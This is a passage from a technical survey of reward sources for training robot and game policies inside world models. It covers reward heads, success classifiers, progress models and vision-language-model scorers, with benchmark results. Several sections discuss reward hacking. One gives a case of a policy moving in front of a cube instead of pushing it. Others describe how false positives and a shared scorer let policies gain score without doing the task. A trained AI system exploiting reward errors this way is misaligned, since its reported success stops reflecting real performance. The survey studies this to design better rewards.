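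| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Practice helped most with the late items and did nothing for the early ones, which the policy already obtained almost every time. It also cut the average time to obtain the iron pickaxe in successful episodes from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds without practising in the real game, though it did so in only about seven of the 1,000 episodes.

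Much of the success came before the policy trained on any imagined reward. A policy that imitated the same recordings without the pretrained world model made an iron pickaxe in only 0.6% of episodes. Pretraining raised this to 16.9%, and practice raised it to 29.0%. The second increase shows that the reward head was accurate enough to improve the policy, but not how often it was wrong. Mistakes seem likely for crafted items because a newly crafted pickaxe appears in the inventory, where Hafner and colleagues report that generated objects are sometimes unclear or change over time.

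### Teaching the model what a near miss looks like

Robot recordings rarely come with event annotations, and most show successes because researchers collect them for policies to imitate. *World-VLA-Loop* found that this leaves video models poor at showing failure. When a gripper closed slightly to one side of an object, existing models such as Cosmos-Predict 2 often generated a successful grasp anyway.

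The team therefore collected near-success data, in which the robot narrowly fails the task because of a small error in position. In the ManiSkill simulator, they produced failures by shifting the target positions slightly and recording policies that failed on their own. This gave 35,000 recordings of successes and failures across 23 tasks. For each new task, they added roughly 50 successes and 50 failures. On the real robot, these came from people operating it by remote control and from the policy's own attempts. Each step has a success label of 1 or 0.

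The world model is a fine-tuned version of Cosmos-Predict 2, a diffusion model. It starts from noise and removes it in stages to produce a compressed video, called the diffusion latents. A small network, the reward head, takes the latents and outputs a reward for each step. Training adds the squared error of these rewards to the usual video loss, so the reward labels train the video model as well as the reward head. The team counts a rollout as a success if the predicted reward exceeds 0.9.

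*World-VLA-Loop* measures the accuracy of the frames and the rewards separately, using 50 action sequences with known outcomes for each of eight tasks. Visual alignment, the share of generated videos whose final frames show the true outcome, averaged 88.5%. Reward alignment, the share for which the reward head gives the true outcome, averaged 87.25%.

Both measures use the real outcome as the standard, so reward alignment can be low because the generated frames are wrong or because the reward head misclassifies them. The similar averages also don't show how often the head's output matches its own video. The two could differ on as many as 24% of rollouts if their errors occur on different ones, or on about 3% if the errors overlap as much as possible. Both measures were lowest on the same two tasks, which suggests some overlap. If so, the reward head often labels the world model's hallucinated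 successes as successes.

Without the near-success data, visual alignment on three tasks fell from 92%, 90% and 90% to 60%, 66% and 54%. Removing the reward head also made the videos less accurate, lowering visual alignment to 68%, 70% and 80%. Learning to predict success apparently helped the model generate the right outcome, which a separate scorer could not have done.

The policy then trained inside the world model with GRPO. In the LIBERO simulator, its success rate rose by an average of 12.7 percentage points over six tasks. On a real robot, the success rate rose from 13.3% (4 of 30 attempts) to 36.7% (11 of 30) for putting a cup on a plate, and from 26.7% (8 of 30) to 40.0% (12 of 30) for pushing a cube into a dustpan. With so few attempts, the second increase could easily be due to chance.

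The team next ran the improved policy on the real robot, added its attempts to the training data, fine-tuned the world model again and repeated the policy training. Success reached 50.0% on the cup and 53.3% on the cube. The new data also corrected a fault from the first round, in which the policy had learned to move in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly. *World-VLA-Loop* calls this reward hacking, meaning that a policy gains score from errors in the reward. It explains that the world model wrongly predicted where such movements lead, so the error began in the dynamics.

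### What a built-in reward costs

A reward head adds little computation because the world model has already produced the state it takes as input. Li, Park and colleagues trained their Flappy Bird heads in 3,000 updates with the world model frozen. The main alternative in *World-VLA-Loop* was to show each generated video to a general vision-language model, which takes more computation. On two LIBERO tasks, policies trained with the reward head reached 97.9% and 91.9%, compared with 93.9% and 88.0% for policies trained with the vision-language model.

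Labelling is the larger burden. Minecraft recordings include events the game logged, but for a real robot someone has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. Labelling a hundred attempts per task is manageable for two tasks but very laborious for a thousand. Dreamer 4 identifies its tasks by number, so a 21st task would need new labels and more training. Text descriptions could in principle let a head generalise to new tasks, but Dreamer 4's designers didn't test that.

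A built-in head is also a poor check on the world model, because its predictions depend on the model's own states. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* that policies can do badly when the model and heads they train in get no fresh data. They froze the final world models of five successful agents and trained new policies inside them from scratch. In the real game of Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the score fell from −5.5 to −20.9 for DreamerV3 and from 18.7 to −21 for STORM. In 23 of 26 Atari games, the new policies did worse than the original DreamerV3 agent. Videos from the frozen Pong models showed balls that vanished or changed direction for no reason, so the dynamics were probably much of the problem.

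Dreamer 4 also trained inside a frozen model and improved, as did the Boxing policies in Li, Park and colleagues' own world model. These policies began by imitating recorded play, unlike those in Lu and colleagues' test, and a penalty kept them close to it. The penalty limited how far they could stray into states where the model and its heads are wrong. The Boxing policies trained in LeWM had the same start and penalty but still got worse, so these precautions aren't always enough. A built-in head therefore suits a fixed set of tasks with logged outcomes, a world model that stays accurate over a whole rollout, a policy that is already competent and, ideally, regular new data from the real environment.

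## Training a separate success classifier or progress model

Unlike a reward head, a separate classifier takes only the generated frames as input, not the world model's internal state. Inaccurate frames can still mislead it, but researchers can train it on ordinary robot recordings, test it before the world model exists and keep it when they replace the world model.

### From labelled attempts to a yes or no

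*WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical method. It records a starting policy making 128 attempts at its tasks, or 1,280 in a larger version of the experiment. It then uses the recordings to fine-tune a video world model and to train the success classifier. In simulation, the starting policy succeeded in about a third of its attempts, so the recordings contained many failures.

The classifier reads clips of eight frames. The last clip of each successful attempt is a positive example. The negative examples are earlier clips from successful attempts and any clips from failed ones, and the team balances the two kinds within each training batch. A video network called VideoMAE, with one added layer, outputs a probability of success *p*. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy

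$$-\big[y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\big],$$

where *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An output of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the clip shows a success and 2.30 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes dominate the loss.

The classifier scores a generated rollout in clips, moving forward one frame at a time. The rollout passes if any clip's score exceeds a threshold, which the team chose using validation attempts. The classifier's F1 score was above 0.95 on every task. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of passed attempts that are successes, and recall, the share of successes that pass.

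Passing a rollout whenever a single clip passes is risky because a 200-frame rollout contains 193 such clips. If each clip of a failed attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of passing by mistake, about 18% of failed attempts would pass. The true figure would be lower because errors on overlapping clips tend to coincide, but a policy in training could still pass with only one moment that looks right. Requiring several clips in a row to pass, like the hold in the mug task, would make mistaken passes less likely.

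With this reward, average success on four simulated tasks rose from 33.6% to 47.1% using 128 recordings, and to 57.6% using 1,280. On a real robot fitting a square piece onto a stick with 5 millimetres of clearance, success rose from 53% to 70%, measured over 30 trials. In one recorded attempt at this task, the real piece jammed but the world model's video didn't show the jam. Zhu and colleagues found such mismatches rare.

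### Choosing the threshold

If a policy succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 might pass 95 of the successes and 90 of the 900 failures. Its precision is then 51%, so nearly half the attempts the policy learns to repeat are failures. At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier might pass 80 successes and 18 failures, which raises precision to 82%, but the update then pushes the policy away from the 20 successes it missed.

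While successes are rare, the higher threshold is usually the better choice, because a consistent false positive gives the policy an easier way to score without doing the task, while a consistent miss keeps it from learning one way of doing it. Once the policy succeeds in 800 of 1,000 attempts, the same classifier has a precision of 97% at a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would then reject another 120 successful attempts to remove 16 failed ones.

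*VLAW* (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model to judge success and raised its threshold for a "yes" to 0.8 to reduce false positives. But an output of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of success. *RoboJev* (2026), an open success detector for robots, applies temperature scaling, a standard correction that brings a network's probabilities closer to the observed frequencies. Temperature scaling doesn't change which of two attempts scores higher, so it can't correct a wrong ranking.

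The threshold matters even more if it also ends the episode. *World-Env* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a small trained head to a frozen vision-language model. At each step the head estimates the probability that the robot has completed the task, and the rollout stops when the estimate exceeds 0.5. A false positive therefore rewards an unfinished attempt and stops it before the robot can finish.

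In World-Env, Xiao and colleagues use the predicted probability of success at the last step as the reward, without rounding it to 0 or 1. Eight failed attempts then receive slightly different scores, and the policy can learn from the differences. WMPO uses a yes-or-no reward, so it has to discard a group of attempts that all fail and generate another. Unrounded scores avoid that extra computation, but the differences between failures may be mostly noise. With five demonstrations per task, World-Env raised average success in the LIBERO simulator from 74.85% to 79.6%, and about two-thirds of the gain came from one of the four sets of tasks.

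### Failures that almost succeed

A policy trained on demonstrations often fails near the end of a task. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes real robots that carried a cube to its target but never opened the gripper, dropped bread by opening the gripper too early, or set a cube down at an angle so that it didn't fall into its hole. Such attempts may differ from successes in only a small part of the image.

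If all the failures in the training data show a mug far from the plate, a classifier can score almost perfectly by checking whether the mug is near the plate. That classifier would then reward a policy for holding the mug above the plate. The classifiers in *Dream to Remember* learn only from demonstrations, so their negative examples come from attempts that go on to succeed. Those examples include a mug on its way to the plate, but no mug that tips over after release. WMPO includes failed attempts, but it draws clips from anywhere in them, and many of those clips will show the approach before anything goes wrong. Drawing more clips from the last second or two of each failed attempt would probably teach the classifier more.

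These examples also go out of date. Once a policy has learned not to drop the mug, it may still fail by leaving the mug half over the rim, a case that is rare in the classifier's training data. Labelling some new attempts after each round of policy training keeps the data relevant.

Researchers can also train the scorer on generated video. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) pairs imagined videos with simulator runs of the same actions, and trains its scorer to predict from the video how well the simulator run went. The scorer learns what generated frames look like, and may also learn signs that a success shown in the video is false. However, as with a reward head trained on imagined states, the label may not match the frames, and the signs may differ in another world model.

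### WoVR's two reward models

A sparse reward is yes-or-no, and a dense reward also scores partial progress. WoVR (Jiang et al.), which trains VLA policies inside a video world model, builds one of each and compares the two while keeping everything else the same.

The sparse model is a ResNet, a small image network, trained on labelled images with binary cross-entropy. It predicts the probability of success from each newly generated frame and gives a reward of 1 if that probability is at least 0.5.

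The dense model is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, with 2 billion parameters. It reads four consecutive frames and the task description, and chooses one of 11 progress levels, from 0 for no progress to 10 for completion. The reward is the level divided by 10. The labels come automatically from the recorded outcomes:

- Every frame of a failed attempt gets level 0.
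- Frames that show success get level 10.
- Earlier frames of a successful attempt get levels 1 to 9, depending on how close in time they are to the first success.

The dense reward made the policy improve faster early in training, but both rewards led to similar final performance. Rollouts with the dense model took about three times as long, so WoVR used the ResNet for its main experiments. The simple ResNet reward, combined with WoVR's methods for limiting and correcting world-model errors, was enough to raise real-world success on one robot from 51.1% to 80.0% across three tasks.

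The two reward models also differ in size, number of input frames and use of text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dense rewards. The slowdown comes from the large network, and a small one could also predict 11 levels. The starting policies were already competent, averaging between 40.5% and 88.1% success in simulation. If a policy succeeds only 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and a dense reward could matter much more.

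A more controlled comparison favours progress scores over yes-or-no rewards. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same vision-language model three ways, to judge whole attempts with a yes or no, a continuous progress score or a progress score from 1 to 5. In three simulated tasks, policies trained on either progress score learned almost as well as those trained on the simulator's success signal, while policies trained on the learned yes-or-no reward did significantly worse. The progress labels came from the simulator's own measure of progress, not from elapsed time as in WoVR.

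### When time stands in for progress

WoVR's labelling rule is cheap because nobody has to judge individual frames, but it can give nearly identical images opposite labels. Suppose that 100 recorded attempts bring the mug to within a centimetre of the plate, and 60 of them succeed. At that moment the label is 9 in the 60 successes and 0 in the 40 failures. The loss is lowest when the model assigns 60% to level 9 and 40% to level 0. If the reward is the most likely level, it is 0.9. Had only 40 attempts succeeded, it would be 0 for the same image. (WoVR also balances the number of examples at each level, which would shift the tipping point.)

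The model therefore learns something closer to the old policy's chance of finishing from a given state than to how much of the task is done. That chance can be useful, but it changes as the policy improves. The rule also teaches the model to give no credit to an attempt that fails at the last centimetre, although credit for partial progress is the main reason to use a dense reward. This may be one reason WoVR's dense reward brought no lasting advantage.

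Time is a poor measure of progress even within successful attempts. If the robot spends 40 of its 100 steps reaching for the mug, the labels rise to about 4 before it has touched anything. They also rise while it pauses, and if it drops the mug and picks it up again, they rise during the fall. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) introduces a benchmark for attempts that include this kind of error and recovery. *Event2Reward* (2026) learns from the relative progress of moments within an attempt, which doesn't depend on elapsed time. It also separates clean successes, clumsy successes, failures and uncertain outcomes, and the model can still learn from an uncertain attempt which moments were further along.

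Whatever labels are used, adding up progress scores can give a robot a reason to delay success. If success ends the episode, a robot that hovers at level 9 for 20 steps gets a total reward of 18, while one that places the mug immediately gets 1. Rewarding the robot only for increases in progress, or only for the final level, removes this incentive.

### Matching a demonstration

Another option is to skip outcome labels and reward similarity to a recorded success. Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-RFT*, call this a "verified reward", though nothing in it checks whether the robot completed the task. It compares each generated frame with the corresponding frame of an expert demonstration:

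$$R = -\sum_t \big[\lambda_1 L_1(\hat{o}_t, o_t) + \lambda_2\,\text{LPIPS}(\hat{o}_t, o_t)\big]$$

Here *ô* is the generated frame and *o* is the reference frame. *L*₁ measures differences between pixels, LPIPS measures differences between features that a vision network extracts, and the two λs are weights.

The team tried three versions in LIBERO, starting from a policy with 86.6% average success. Comparing the policy's actions directly with the expert's added only 1.1 points. Comparing generated frames with real ones helped more. In the best version, the world model generated both videos, one from the policy's actions and one from the expert's, and the policy reached 91.1% success after 400 training steps. Any blur or colour shift that the world model adds then appears in both videos and largely cancels out.

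This reward needs no failed attempts, but it penalises a robot that places the mug correctly by a different route. It may also barely penalise a small but decisive error, because a mug just off the edge of the plate changes few pixels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the demonstrations limits the policy. A similarity reward is therefore best suited to making a policy more consistent at a task an expert has already demonstrated.

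### Reward models for many tasks

A small classifier needs new labels for every task, whereas general robot reward models take the instruction as an input and are meant to score tasks they haven't seen. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned a vision-language model to answer whether the robot had completed its task. RoboJev also gives yes-or-no answers and was trained on labelled attempts, though it hasn't been used to train a policy. Most of the newer models predict progress, either alongside success or instead of it.

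RoboReward scores a whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Recorded failures were scarce, so Lee and colleagues made some from successes. They paired some videos with the wrong instruction, such as a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with the instruction to put it on a shelf, and cut other videos short. On 2,831 attempts whose labels people had checked, the larger RoboReward model was off by 0.665 points on average, slightly better than GPT-5 mini at 0.691. The smaller model's average error was 0.845 points when its training data included the artificial failures and 1.450 when it didn't.

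An average error of two-thirds of a point is large for detecting success, because a single point separates a near miss from a success. The artificial failures don't help much with this, since a successful attempt cut short never shows a mistake such as a mug tipping over. In real-robot training with rewards from RoboReward, a policy's success rate rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. With rewards from a person, it reached 75% with the monkey and 90% with the drawer.

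*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on failed attempts without needing progress labels for them. The model predicts progress and success at every frame, and it also learns to pick the better of two videos, so it only has to learn that a successful attempt is better than a failed one. The training data contain over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many real failures. Other comparisons pair a video with the wrong instruction or play part of it backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work.

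The table compares this model with earlier ones, including VLAC, ReWiND and Robo-Dopamine, which *Dream2Reward* (2026) summarises. The scores come from Robometer's own test on 976 new recordings and measure how well a model ranks failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. A score of 1 means the model's ranking matches the correct one perfectly, and 0 means the two are unrelated. Without ties, a score of 0.64 means the model orders 82% of pairs correctly.

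| Model | What it predicts | Ranking score (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND, retrained on Robometer's data | Progress | 0.01 |
| VLAC | Change in progress between frames | 0.08 |
| Robo-Dopamine, without its usual goal image | Change in progress between frames | 0.45 |
| RoboReward 4B | Score from 1 to 5 | 0.50 |
| Robometer | Progress, success and preference | 0.64 |

A more common test checks whether predicted progress rises steadily during successful videos, but a model could pass it by counting frames. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on progress alone, it scored 0.93 on that test and 0.31 on ranking attempts. Adding comparisons and failed attempts to the training doubled the ranking score but barely changed the first score, which rose to 0.94. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) also warns that such metrics validate different properties. Ranking is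 more relevant to training a policy, because the policy has to learn which of its attempts was better.

In real-robot training, Robometer raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward, which often gave the maximum score for picking up the wrong object. Robometer also raised success from 20% to 70% in a model-based experiment with the DreamZero system, the Robometer test closest to training in a generated world. Each success rate is based on 20 trials.

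These models do less well when the policy is trained from scratch. On 12 simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues found that RoboReward, Robometer, VLAC and Robo-Dopamine trained such policies less successfully than their own method, which asks a general model, without further training, whether the task succeeded. Their method also rewards the policy for imitating a generated demonstration, so the result doesn't show that detecting success is better on its own than measuring progress. They also report that on a real robot, RoboReward was poor at distinguishing near successes from successes, and the policy didn't improve reliably.

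Fine-tuning on local data can help if the data include failures. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on 11,000 recorded failures, corrections and successes, its ranking score on that dataset rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Robometer's underlying vision-language model, fine-tuned in the same way but without the earlier reward training, reached only 0.07. By contrast, when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Robo-Dopamine on three to five successful demonstrations per task, it improved on some tasks and got worse on others.

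## Asking a general vision-language model to score attempts

A general vision-language model can score an attempt without any training on robots or games. The same model can judge whether a mug is on a plate, a drawer is closed or a video game scene contains a campfire, so adding a task only requires a sentence describing it. This is useful in generated worlds, where a text prompt can produce a scene that has no labelled attempts.

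### Choosing the frames and the question

Scoring only the final frame takes the least compute, but it makes the verdicts less reliable. *RoboJev*, a detector fine-tuned from a general model, normally receives ten frames. With only the final frames, its AUROC on unfamiliar robots and laboratories fell from 0.890 to 0.776. AUROC is the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Going from four frames to ten made less difference. The general model that RoboJev was fine-tuned from improved from 0.880 to 0.900, and part of that gain may come from a change in the prompt.

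Generated video is a reason to sample more densely, because a mug that jumps onto the plate between two frames looks fine in the last one. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) sends Gemini 3.1 Pro all 81 frames of each generated clip. The prompt tells it to penalise three faults of world models:

- a gripper that comes near an object without touching it
- an object that keeps moving towards the goal after the gripper has withdrawn
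- a goal state that appears after a sudden jump

With this prompt, the scorer fails some rollouts that end with the mug on the plate, because the robot's actions probably wouldn't have put it there. The scorer therefore also catches some dynamics errors.

A vision-language model can score an attempt with a yes or no, a number or both. *OSCAR* (2026), a world model for several kinds of robot, has GPT-5 look at 32 frames and return a yes-or-no verdict, a progress score from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason.

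A rubric also lists what earns points. For the mug task, it might give 20 points for grasping the mug, 50 for standing it upright inside the rim, 20 for letting go and 10 for leaving the plate in place. A robot that does everything except let go would score 80 and pass a threshold of 50, even though the attempt fails under the task definition. A rubric used for success detection therefore needs some conditions that an attempt must meet regardless of its score.

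Asking the model to compare two attempts avoids the need for a scoring scale. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) combines comparisons with absolute scores. In its tests, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the image closer to the goal in over 70% of pairs on every task. But comparing every pair in a group of eight attempts takes 28 questions, instead of the eight needed to score each attempt once.

Examples can make any of these questions easier to answer. The GPT-5 prompt in *Position* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, has optional slots for attempts with known rewards, written descriptions of failures and frames that show failures. A picture of a mug half over the rim is easy to add, but adding examples for a thousand tasks would lose much of the convenience of a general model.

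### Fitting the prompt to human preferences

Developers can calibrate a prompt by showing people pairs of attempts and asking which is better. They then use the prompt to score both attempts, count how often the preferred one gets the higher score, and revise the wording. Google DeepMind fitted SIMA 2's rubric to human preference pairs from a small set of attempts. Calibrating a prompt takes much less data than fine-tuning because the scoring model's weights don't change.

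A small set can still give misleading results. If a prompt produces judgments that match people's on 80 of 100 pairs, the standard error is four percentage points, so a revision that matches on 83 may be no better. Trying many revisions on the same pairs also makes it more likely that the top one scored well by chance, which is a reason to keep some pairs aside for a final test.

Preference pairs can't determine where success begins, so the threshold needs separate evidence. Google DeepMind also had attempts labelled as successes or failures, but it mentions only the pairs when describing how it arrived at the rubric.

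*OSCAR* tests GPT-5 as a scorer on 100 labelled real-robot attempts, 50 successes and 50 failures. GPT-5 passed 66% of the successes and 10% of the failures. At these rates, if a policy succeeds only 10% of the time, 42% of the attempts GPT-5 passes would be real successes (its precision).

### How SIMA 2 trains on Gemini's scores

SIMA 2 plays 3D games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. Google DeepMind built it on a Gemini model and first trained it on human play and on tasks with verification functions. The team added two other Gemini models, one to set tasks and one to score attempts, so that SIMA 2 could improve in new worlds without more human demonstrations.

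The task setter receives the current state of the game and proposes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out. It can change the task as the agent plays. Developers can steer it through its prompt, for example towards crafting. They can also give it the agent's latest results so that it sets more tasks that use the agent's weak skills.

The reward model scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more counts as success. Its rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts, and the cycle repeats. Rewarding directness discourages the agent from wandering until it happens to reach the goal, but a higher score may then reflect fewer unnecessary actions instead of more completed tasks.

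The team tested this first in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never trained on. The team used a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries, extinguishing a campfire and opening the menu of a workshop hut, to separate the effects of the scoring and the task setter. At first, the agent passed fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of training, it passed them all, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

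The next experiment in ASKA added the task setter, with a prompt that favoured gathering, crafting and building. The agent had trouble with the game's unfamiliar crafting menu, so the task setter's tasks focused on the menu until the agent learned to use it. People then guided the trained agent with instructions through the technology tree, the game's sequence of items and buildings. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

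The third experiment used worlds generated by Genie 3. The agent practised in urban scenes, mainly on navigation tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. The team also tested it in natural scenes it had not practised in, on tasks such as walking to a red mushroom. It scored higher than the original agent on most of them.

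### Which gains had another check

For the fixed ASKA tasks and the Genie 3 tasks, the same kind of Gemini scorer supplied both the training signal and the reported scores. If this scorer passed an agent that stopped three metres short of a campfire, training would make stopping short more common. The evaluation would count those attempts as successes, so the score could rise even if the agent reached fewer campfires.

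Testing in natural scenes shows that the gains aren't limited to the streets and shops where the agent practised. But it doesn't rule out a shared scoring error, since the scorer could make the same mistake there. The human comparison has this weakness too, because Gemini also scored the human players and its rubric penalises detours. A gain of 25 points also doesn't mean that the success rate rose by 25 percentage points, since a task that goes from 20 to 45 still fails and one that goes from 60 to 85 had already passed.

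The technology-tree run had a check besides Gemini's scores, because the game's own rules determine whether the player has built a shelter. The run is the best evidence in the SIMA 2 paper that training on those scores taught the agent real skills. However, people chose the instructions, so it doesn't show that the agent could plan the sequence itself. It also took place in an ordinary game, so it doesn't test what happens when a generated world shows a shelter the agent never built.

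Google DeepMind could have done more checks. It already had coded tests for ASKA and used them to compare SIMA 2 with its predecessor, but it reported the gains on the fixed tasks only as Gemini scores. For Genie 3, human ratings of a sample of videos would have shown whether the agent really reached its targets more often.

In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy with GRPO inside the video world model of Quevedo and colleagues, using a yes-or-no reward from GPT-4o. They then tested the policy on real robots through AutoEval, an automated test facility, with 50 attempts per task. Success at putting an eggplant in a sink rose from 4% to 72%, and at putting it in a basket from 8% to 78%. Success at opening a drawer rose from 40% to 58%, while closing one stayed at 62%. None of these tasks was in the reinforcement learning data, so rewards from even an older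 VLM were accurate enough for the training to generalize.

How the policy used the scores also mattered. When Sharma and colleagues instead trained it to imitate the original demonstrations and the generated rollouts that a VLM judged successful, success on the two eggplant tasks reached only 10% and 17%. GRPO may have done better because it also pushes the policy away from failed attempts, which imitation discards.

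### Asking once, about a well-chosen frame

Liu and colleagues' method, VLMeg, outperformed several robot reward models at training policies from scratch. It uses GPT-5.5 only to answer questions about whether the robot succeeded. The team argues that VLMs are good at answering questions about images but less suited to predicting precise rewards. Training a VLM to predict rewards takes many labels and rules out leading closed models. VLMeg uses GPT-5.5 without further training and is designed to make each question easy.

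It does this in three steps:

1. The team fine-tunes a video generator on three to five successful demonstrations. At the start of each episode, the generator produces a video of the robot completing the task from the current starting image.
2. During the episode, a small network compares each camera image with the later frames of that video. If no image reaches a similarity of 0.95, the episode gets a success reward of 0 and GPT-5.5 receives no question.
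3. Otherwise, VLMeg selects the most similar image, called the key observation. GPT-5.5 receives this image, the starting image and the last frame of the generated video, and answers 1 or 0.

The reward at each step is

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{expl}} + 10\,b,$$

where *b* is GPT-5.5's answer for the episode and the other term rewards progress along the generated video. That term helps the robot get close enough to success for GPT-5.5 to be worth asking. The weight of 10 is a compromise. In tests on two tasks, a weight of 1 led to poor learning on one and slower learning on the other, and a weight of 50 hurt the second.

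Reference images greatly improved the VLM's accuracy in a small test with 20 images of a faucet task. In half of the images, the robot's arm was in the right place but had not moved the faucet. The VLM was right 42% of the time without reference images, which is worse than guessing, and 100% of the time with them. But when the arm's pose differed from the demonstration, the VLM recognised only 20% of successes and 80% of failures, which is no better than guessing overall. This is why VLMeg looks for the image closest to the generated success.

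Selecting the frame also improved training. Using the final frame of every episode instead required more calls, produced less accurate answers and trained worse policies. A version without GPT-5.5 could reward the robot for copying the arm movement without moving the object. On three tasks with a real arm, VLMeg replaced the success signal that a person would otherwise give by keyboard, and people had to intervene less as training went on.

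When the team replaced GPT-5.5 with an open model of 8 billion parameters, the policies did much worse. Part of VLMeg's advantage over the smaller robot reward models therefore probably comes from its stronger VLM. When Lee and colleagues kept the underlying model the same, progress scores worked better than yes-or-no rewards.

In the selection step, a robot that closes the faucet from an unusual angle may never match the generated video and so receive no success reward. The key observation may also show a mug on the plate just before it falls off. Liu and colleagues trained their policies in a conventional simulator and on a real robot. In a generated world, the mug might also jump onto the plate, which can't be detected from one image, so it would be safer to send GPT-5.5 the frames around the key observation as well.

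### How often current models are right

The most recent comparison comes from the October 2026 tests of *RoboJev*. The general models in the table received four frames from one camera. The first two columns give balanced accuracy and the third gives ordinary accuracy.

| Model | SO-101 robot arm (268 attempts) | Other laboratories and robots (459) | Clear community videos (135) |
|---|---|---|---|
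| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% | 92.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% | 94.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5% | 74.4% | 92.6% |

The community figures make the models look better than they are, because they exclude the 65 of the 200 videos in which a human labeller couldn't tell whether the robot had succeeded. The drop in the middle column matters more to anyone with a new robot or a new world. None of these models had special training on the SO-101 arm, so the drop probably reflects harder tasks and camera views.

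Fine-tuning helped only on the familiar robot, the SO-101 arm, where *RoboJev* scored 95.2% and the general model it started from scored 88.1%. On attempts from the other laboratories, *RoboJev* scored 78.2%, slightly below the original model's 79.4%. Its probabilities also became less reliable there, often understating the chance of success. Anyone using such a model in a new setting should therefore choose the threshold using some labelled attempts from that setting.

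In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) found a similar pattern across 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. Three-quarters of the failures happened naturally, whereas many earlier benchmarks used staged or edited ones. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77%. All five models fine-tuned to judge robot attempts did worse than the general models they started from, though two of the differences were tiny. The 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model scored 62%, compared with 67.5% for its starting model. For unfamiliar tasks, a general model may therefore be more accurate as well as more convenient.

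### Contact, depth and wording

Accuracy depends heavily on what evidence the model needs from the frames. Navasardyan and colleagues found that models did well when an object's movement revealed the outcome. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a part is fully seated, no model in the main comparison exceeded 60% accuracy. The mug task involves both kinds of evidence, since a mug on the floor is easy to recognise but a mug held two millimetres above the plate is hard to distinguish from one resting on it.

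More cameras don't always solve the problem. In one example, grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one angle, but two other views showed them still on the table. The model received all three views and answered that the robot had succeeded. The reasoning the team read often included a reason for doubt, but the model passed the attempt anyway. The team read only a small share of the errors, mostly from one model, so this doesn't show how common the pattern is. GPT-5 erred in the opposite direction in the *OSCAR* check, where it missed a third of the successes. The direction of the bias evidently varies with the model, the prompt and the videos, so it has to be measured for each combination.

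Longer reasoning isn't a reliable sign of a better answer. In *FailBench*, one model wrote an average of 1,868 characters of reasoning for its wrong answers and 1,464 for its right ones. Cropping the video raised average accuracy from 77.3% to 79.7%. Gemini 3 Flash received four frames and the instruction, drew a box around the area that would show whether the attempt succeeded, and then judged the attempt from the cropped video. Cropping corrected 223 judgments but made 160 correct ones wrong, and accuracy on the assembly tasks reached only 59%.

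Rewording the task can change the score a model gives the same video. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, collected 2,390 robot attempts and about nine rewordings of the instruction for each. Three models, two of which were also among those tested, checked that the meaning hadn't changed. The team treated scores of 1 and 2 on a 1-to-5 scale as failure and 4 and 5 as success, then counted the attempts that received both verdicts under different wordings.

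The largest rewordings switched between describing the action ("put the mug on the plate") and describing the goal ("the mug should be on the plate"). With these rewordings, GPT-5.1 gave contradictory verdicts on 30% of attempts, Gemini 3 Flash on 31% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16%. A single rewording reversed GPT-5.1's original verdict less often, about 10% of the time. Larger models and explicit reasoning didn't reliably reduce the contradictions. The smaller RoboReward model gave contradictory verdicts on only 9% of attempts, but the videos came from RoboReward's own benchmark, which may have favoured it.

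In GRPO, every attempt in a group has the same instruction, so a prompt wording that raises all the scores equally doesn't affect the update. A wording does harm when it changes the verdict on only some attempts. Developers can test for this by scoring a sample of attempts under several wordings. During training, they could reward only attempts that pass under two or three wordings, but each extra wording adds a call to the model.

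### What each score costs

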